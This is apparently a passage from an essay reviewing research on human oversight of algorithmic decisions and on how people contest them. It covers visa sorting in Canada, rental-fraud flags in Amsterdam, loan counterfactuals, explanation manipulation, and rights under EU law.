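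The requirement to remain aware of automation bias may be the hardest to put into practice. Even the trained physicians in Lahore scored lower when the advice they received contained planted errors. A provider could satisfy the wording with a warning in the manual, but someone would have to test whether the warning helped users catch more mistakes.

### Can a rule make oversight work?

Ben Green's conclusion that people can't reliably oversee algorithms is also an argument against laws of this kind, which rely on people to do so. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some required that staff be free to override the algorithm, and others required meaningful human involvement.

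Green also argues that the policies do harm by making faulty tools seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of an inaccurate algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, that person can take the blame, while the managers who bought the tool and the company that built it escape responsibility. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public could then review the proposal before the agency adopted it.

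The nursing cases fit the second argument better than the first. Beebe and Hart both noticed what they took to be a serious problem with following an alert, but lacked the authority to act easily on it. Yet their hospitals could truthfully say that AI only supported their staff's judgement. A hospital can use that assurance to defend its decision to use the alert, while a nurse who complies may still have to answer for the result.

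Green's proposal would help, because a hospital that had to produce evidence would need to find out what happens when nurses object. It might learn that they rarely override an alert, and that those who try wait a long time for a physician. But the example of the child-protection teams in Colorado suggests that his general conclusion about human ability may be too pessimistic.

Banks replies to Green that oversight depends on relations among the people around the system. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether one person alone can catch its errors. Bihorac draws a similar idea from the physician Joshua Sharfstein, whose conditions for using AI in medicine include the people around the technology and the relationships through which its advice reaches patients.

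In Hart's case, the patient might have received the fluids if a physician had not overheard the argument, even with the same alert, nurse and legal rights.

A hospital can arrange for a nurse who disputes an alert to reach a doctor within minutes, including at night, rather than depend on a doctor overhearing the argument. It can also tell doctors to examine the patient before siding with the alert. Green's demand for evidence applies to these arrangements too. The hospital could record how often nurses asked for a second opinion, how long they waited and how many of the disputed alerts turned out to be false, without naming the nurses.

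## People who contest decisions made about them

People whose applications for a visa, loan or benefit fail have no power to override the decision. A judge can depart from a risk score, and a nurse who doubts an alert can examine the patient, but these applicants have to persuade someone who has that power, often without knowing what that person saw or why they decided as they did.

### How visa applicants explain refusals to one another

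Canada's immigration department uses an algorithm to sort temporary visa applications from people overseas. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared what the department disclosed about this system with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

The main disclosure is an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that the department had to complete. It has 65 questions about risks and 41 about ways to reduce them, but only nine of the 65 ask for a long written answer. According to the completed form, the algorithm sorts applications by complexity and can find an applicant eligible, but only officers can refuse one, and they do not learn the algorithm's rules or see its analysis. The department rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its impact on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

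Canada's National Research Council also reviewed the system and identified the model as a decision tree, which reaches a result through a series of simple questions. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. However, the department did not explain the model to applicants. The form gave little detail about which facts the tree uses or how the sorting affects waiting times, and many of the supporting documents are not public.

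Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five immigration forums and used software to group them by topic. Three of the 42 groups, with about 5% of the posts, concerned the kind of visa whose applications the algorithm sorts. Applicants wanted to know why officers refused people, how long a decision would take, and whether to apply now or later, alone or with their families, but they rarely mentioned an algorithm.

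One person posted about a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours on the way to Japan. The friend had reported having C$1,500 for the stay. The officer refused him, partly because his finances were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel", and the poster asked, "Is this not enough?" The officer's stated reason didn't include the amount he needed. Other users answered questions like this from experience, advising applicants to show that they owned property, include a letter from their employer approving leave, and avoid any hint that they planned to immigrate.

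This is sensemaking that uses other applicants' results as cues, and it can easily go wrong. When the official processing time rose from about 210 days to more than 390, one user reported getting an answer after 270 days. Such reports make waits look shorter than they are, because people who are still waiting have no final figure to share. Another user wrongly reasoned that because the official time was an average, a normal application should take half as long. People in unusual situations also find few comparable cases. Das and colleagues warn that guessing at the criteria may tempt some applicants to misrepresent their circumstances, which could lead to more checks and longer delays for everyone.

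Delay can do harm that a later approval does not undo, though the department had classed the system's effects as reversible. One woman wanted her parents with her when she gave birth in November, but officers had already refused them once and she feared that a second refusal would hurt their chances in future. Applicants also suspected that nationality and earlier visas affected how long they waited, while the department's form discussed bias mainly in relation to gender. The posts can't show whether these suspicions were right, or whether the algorithm lengthened anyone's wait. Approving simple cases automatically might even free officers to handle the others sooner.

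An officer refused the man with the layover, so publishing the decision tree would not have helped him. He needed the officer's reasoning, including how much money would have been enough. The tree could help applicants who want to know why they are still waiting. It could also affect refusals indirectly, since an officer who has to assess someone's eligibility may guess that the algorithm did not approve it.

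### What homeowners wanted after an accusation

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people in Europe and North America what they would need to contest an algorithmic decision. All had rented out their homes to visitors. Each read a mock letter from their city accusing them of renting illegally and warning of a fine of up to €21,750. They could object by phone within six weeks.

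The scenario came from Amsterdam, which had designed an algorithm to estimate the probability that a home reported by a neighbour or a rental platform was an illegal holiday rental. The city had not yet used it by January 2024. In the interviews, an information sheet listed the features that had raised the homeowner's score. The street contributed most (+3.87), followed by whether the report was anonymous (+2.5).

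Participants found this list of little use. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one of them said. They wanted to know which rule they had supposedly broken and what proof the city had. Illegal rentals may be more common on some streets, but no one can tell from an address whether a particular owner broke the rules.

The participants asked for help understanding the accusation, support while they challenged it, and officials who took responsibility for mistakes. To understand the accusation, they wanted a short, clear account of their own case, with further details available, and someone to discuss it with. How much they wanted to know about the algorithm depended on what they could do with the information. Those who knew little about AI mostly had no interest in how it worked, while participants who had worked on fairness in AI wanted to question how its developers had built it.

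Participants' responses also depended on the situation they imagined. An owner with a licence could send a copy, but an owner who had never rented out the home would have to prove that they hadn't. Some participants started to question the algorithm itself, but only in the second situation.

Participants preferred support from a human reviewer who would listen and who understood AI. Many wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, because the city would know much more than they did. Some also wanted to find other people who had received the letter. One participant would not try to discredit the AI on their own but thought a group of recipients could.

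Participants also thought it unfair to have to correct the AI's mistakes at all. One suggested that the city contact people before sending a warning and discuss why the system had flagged them. If the flag proved wrong, the reviewer would stop the system from flagging that person again. A few wanted compensation for the time they had lost.

All the participants had university degrees, and none faced a real accusation. A few said they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview, although some of them only raised concerns about the algorithm after reading it. Real recipients might therefore ask fewer questions about the system and concentrate on clearing their names.

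### What a refused borrower needs to know

Suppose a bank's algorithm refuses a loan, and the bank tells the applicant that it would have approved her if her income had been $5,000 higher. She now has recourse, meaning she knows how she might succeed next time, but she still doesn't know whether the refusal was wrong.

Suppose the applicant needed an income of $45,000 and the bank's records show $40,000. If she does earn $40,000, the bank applied its rule correctly. If she earns $46,000 and the record is out of date, the bank should have approved the loan. It would give her the same explanation in both cases. If it had told her that she needed $45,000, she could have spotted the mistake immediately. Showing her the whole record would be better still, because it might also contain an error about her debts.

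Huang and Grote make a similar point about a bank that has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for a mortgage applicant. A counterfactual explanation could expose the mistake only if it happened to mention that ratio, so they recommend checking the record with the applicant instead.

They find counterfactuals more useful against discrimination, as when the employer would have hired Kenji, the job applicant, if he were white. But a single counterfactual can't rule out discrimination. A model might still reject a Black woman if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Testing every combination of three protected traits, with one alternative for each, would require seven counterfactuals, and testing ten traits would require 1,023.

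Counterfactuals can also help a person show that a generally sound pattern doesn't apply to them. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that his rating would be lower if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and too little iron can cause fatigue, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much. This gives him a good reason to dispute the prediction, but he can recognize it only if he knows enough medicine to see why his diet mattered.

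Freiesleben and colleagues instead begin by asking what would make the refusal wrong by the bank's own standards. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with more than a 20% chance of default. It has made a mistake if the applicant's true chance, given the facts it considers, is 15%. If the true chance is 25%, the refusal follows the bank's policy, even though three out of four such applicants would repay. That applicant can still win by producing a fact the bank left out, such as a signed contract for a better job. Yaojun's diagnosis is the same kind of fact.

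Their most unusual ground for a challenge is disagreement between equally accurate models. Suppose the bank trains 100 models on the same data. The models are about equally accurate and differ only in choices such as the random numbers used to start the training. Seventy refuse the applicant and 30 approve her. Either the refusals or the approvals are wrong, so at least 30 models are wrong about her. If the bank picked one model at random, it had at least a 30% chance of picking a mistaken one.

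This shows that an arbitrary choice unrelated to her could have changed the result, but not that refusing her was a mistake. If the refusal was correct, the bank happened to use one of the 70 models that classified her correctly. The arbitrariness of the choice is a good reason for a person to look at her application again, but a weaker reason to approve it.

Huang and Grote agree with Freiesleben and colleagues that the usual explanations are not enough. Both papers propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. The loan applicant, for example, could enter her true income and see whether the decision changed. The limit is needed because unrestricted access might reveal other people's data or let someone copy the model. Huang and Grote would also provide a case worker who knows which questions are worth asking.

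Huang and Grote want enough evidence to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that should reverse the decision. A counterfactual can be enough for a review without being enough for a reversal. The two groups disagree less about discrimination, because Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set ethical objections aside.

Freiesleben and colleagues mostly consider a bank that wants to find its mistakes, since it would like to lend to people who will repay, but Huang and Grote expect that some organisations would rather hide their mistakes.

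### When the explainer chooses the explanation

In *Post-hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg and three colleagues argue that different methods, or different settings of the same method, can give different explanations of one decision, and that there is usually no way to tell which is correct. An organisation that expects a challenge can therefore choose the explanation that suits it best, and the person who receives it cannot prove that it was the wrong choice.

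An organisation can produce a convenient explanation without lying. If it uses SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs, it can choose whom to compare the person with. If a bank compares a refused applicant with the average applicant in the whole city, her district may account for much of the refusal. If it compares her with the average applicant from her own district, the district will contribute nothing, because everyone in that comparison lives there. Both calculations are correct, but only the first would help her challenge the use of her address.

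The argument is weaker where both sides want to find mistakes, as when a hospital examines its own sepsis alert. Letting applicants choose the questions would also take some of this power away from the bank. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes a right to query such systems but warns that a company could make its model behave differently during tests, as in emissions-testing fraud. He suggests that regulators run their own unannounced tests.

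Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, objects even to honest counterfactual explanations when they come from the state. If a child-protection algorithm told parents to move home or get mental health treatment to keep their child, they would have little choice but to obey, whether or not the advice made sense to them. The explanation would help them get what they want, but it would also give the government more control over their lives. Pamuk argues that publishing technical details is no solution either, because it mainly empowers the AI experts who can understand them.

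Pamuk would instead require governments to justify the whole system in terms the public can understand, using standards set through politics. Canada's immigration department might have to state which groups wait longest and why it considers this fair. People could reject those reasons without knowing anything about decision trees. The man with the layover would not learn from such a justification why C$1,500 was too little. It would be more useful for disputes that no single case can settle, such as whether nationality should affect how long people wait.

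### Five ways a challenge can fail

Even a perfect explanation does little to help someone who has nowhere to complain. Stewart describes five points where a challenge can fail.

| Failure | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | A company rejects an application without giving a reason | A duty to explain |
| Explanation without evidence | A lender cites "insufficient credit history", but the applicant can't check its assessment | Access to the data, similar cases or a way to test the system |
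| Evidence without a forum | A platform removes a post and shows when it did so, but offers no appeal | A required route for appeals |
| A forum without standards | A platform hears appeals, but its reviewers follow no published rules | Published standards and past decisions |
| Standards without a remedy | A credit bureau admits a mistake but doesn't correct the record | A duty to put mistakes right |

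The man with the layover had a reason but could not check it, so his challenge would have failed at the second point. The mock letter about holiday rentals gave homeowners a number to call but no explanation of what would count as proof of innocence.

Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. People who had at least some access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases, while those without it won 1 of 11. The quality of the organisation's explanation seemed to make no difference. Among people with access to evidence, the win rate was 94% both for those given a detailed explanation and for those given none. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence lost.

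These figures can't show that access to evidence would help other people win, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers seldom take cases they can't prove. One person classified all the cases, and some of the totals differ between tables. The classification is also partly circular. In doubtful cases, Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which people with strong cases can usually do.

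In six cases against online platforms, the claimants had full access to evidence about the algorithms but still lost, because American law shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

Stewart's proposed right to query would let people collect evidence without going to court. He imagines an employer's algorithm that scores Maria, who is 58, at 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. It might reply that the year also changes how much experience she appears to have, so her test would start an argument about age discrimination but not settle it.

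### What European law gives a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

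The word "solely" excludes many decisions in which an official has the final say. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this exclusion in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Stewart notes that the court did not address whether people may test the system.

In a 2025 case involving the credit company Dun & Bradstreet, the court held that people must receive an understandable account of how an automated decision used their data. It suggested that it might be enough to show how much different data would have changed the result. An explanation like the one about $5,000 in extra income could therefore satisfy the law without showing the applicant whether the bank had made a mistake.

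Freiesleben and colleagues think the regulation supports stronger demands. They argue that the right to give one's point of view should include submitting new evidence, and that the duty to correct inaccurate data implies letting people see it. They also interpret the right to an explanation as allowing people to query the model and learn how much equally good models disagree. No court has yet adopted all of this interpretation.

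Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision based on an AI's output if the decision seriously affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. The right covers fully automated decisions and those that people make with an AI's help, and it applies to most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and it may not take practical effect until the Act's high-risk rules do, which lawmakers postponed to December 2027.

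A claimant whose caseworker relied on a score may be entitled to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act, but that article does not give anyone a right to contest the decision or to test the AI. The power to override in Article 14 belongs to the people who oversee the system. The claimant may therefore have to use an ordinary appeal to challenge the result.

### Advice for a welfare claimant

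In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) asked 14 experts on AI regulation to advise a fictional welfare claimant whom an algorithm had flagged for possible fraud. The case was based on a real system at CAF, the French family benefits agency. The system scores about 13 million households, and the agency selects around 100,000 of them each year for detailed investigation. In 2024, civil society groups alleged that the system discriminated against marginalised people.

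One expert thought that the claimant "doesn't stand a chance". The expert said that the model's indicators were biased against people like her and that she could do little to change them. This may be too pessimistic about the final result, because a flag only starts an investigation. If an investigator wrongly concluded that she had hidden income, she could still answer with payslips and bank statements. Disputing the decision to investigate her would be much harder, because the agency might have followed all its rules.

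In that situation, the policy behind the rules may be at fault, and several experts doubted that individual explanations or complaints would help much until that policy changed. They distinguished going to court from using other channels, such as a mediator or an ombudsperson, and acting alone from acting with others. A group could challenge the pattern of decisions through a class action or a campaign, though one expert added that people often care more about their own privacy than about privacy as a cause.

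The experts also advised the agency, and one predicted that it would be "submerged by requests and contestation" if it made contesting easy. Handling the challenges would be expensive, but if many succeeded, that would be evidence that the flags were often wrong.

### Contesting as a group

A group can find a pattern that none of its members could see alone, since each person may have only their own result to look at. In one of Stewart's cases, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law examined a company's hiring results across many applicants and showed that its software was filtering out older people. The company settled for $365,000.

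People who pool their own experiences rarely have such complete data. Suppose 12 homeowners who received mistaken warnings find that nine of them live on the same street. The algorithm may still be fair to that street if three-quarters of all warnings go there because it has the most holiday rentals, since a warning there would then be no more likely to be mistaken than one elsewhere. The homeowners would need the city's full figures to find out, just as visa applicants would need more than the cases people choose to post on Reddit.

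Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, followed 43 public disputes and recorded how institutions resisted. Some denied responsibility, as Air Canada did when it argued that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions". Others denied the harm, tried to limit who could complain, defended the algorithm as the best option or kept information secret. Some made small concessions, as Arkansas did when it adjusted individual claimants' home care but resisted changing the algorithm that had cut it, so a person could win without helping anyone else in the same position.

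In the 43 disputes studied, groups tended to win quickly when the harm was obvious, an institution had clearly caused it, and that institution had an easy alternative. In 2020, for example, British students forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had set their A-level grades, and the dispute ended within a year. Google employees' campaign against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government attracted publicity but failed because the contract prevented the company from withdrawing. All 43 disputes attracted public attention, so they can't be used to estimate how often groups succeed in general.

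In Idaho, disabled people challenged a formula that had cut their budgets for care. When the state claimed that the formula was a trade secret, they argued instead that the state had given them no fair opportunity to contest the cuts, which they could show without first proving that the formula was wrong. In 2017 they won a court-ordered replacement. Pi and colleagues found that the state had still not fully introduced it fourteen years after the dispute began.
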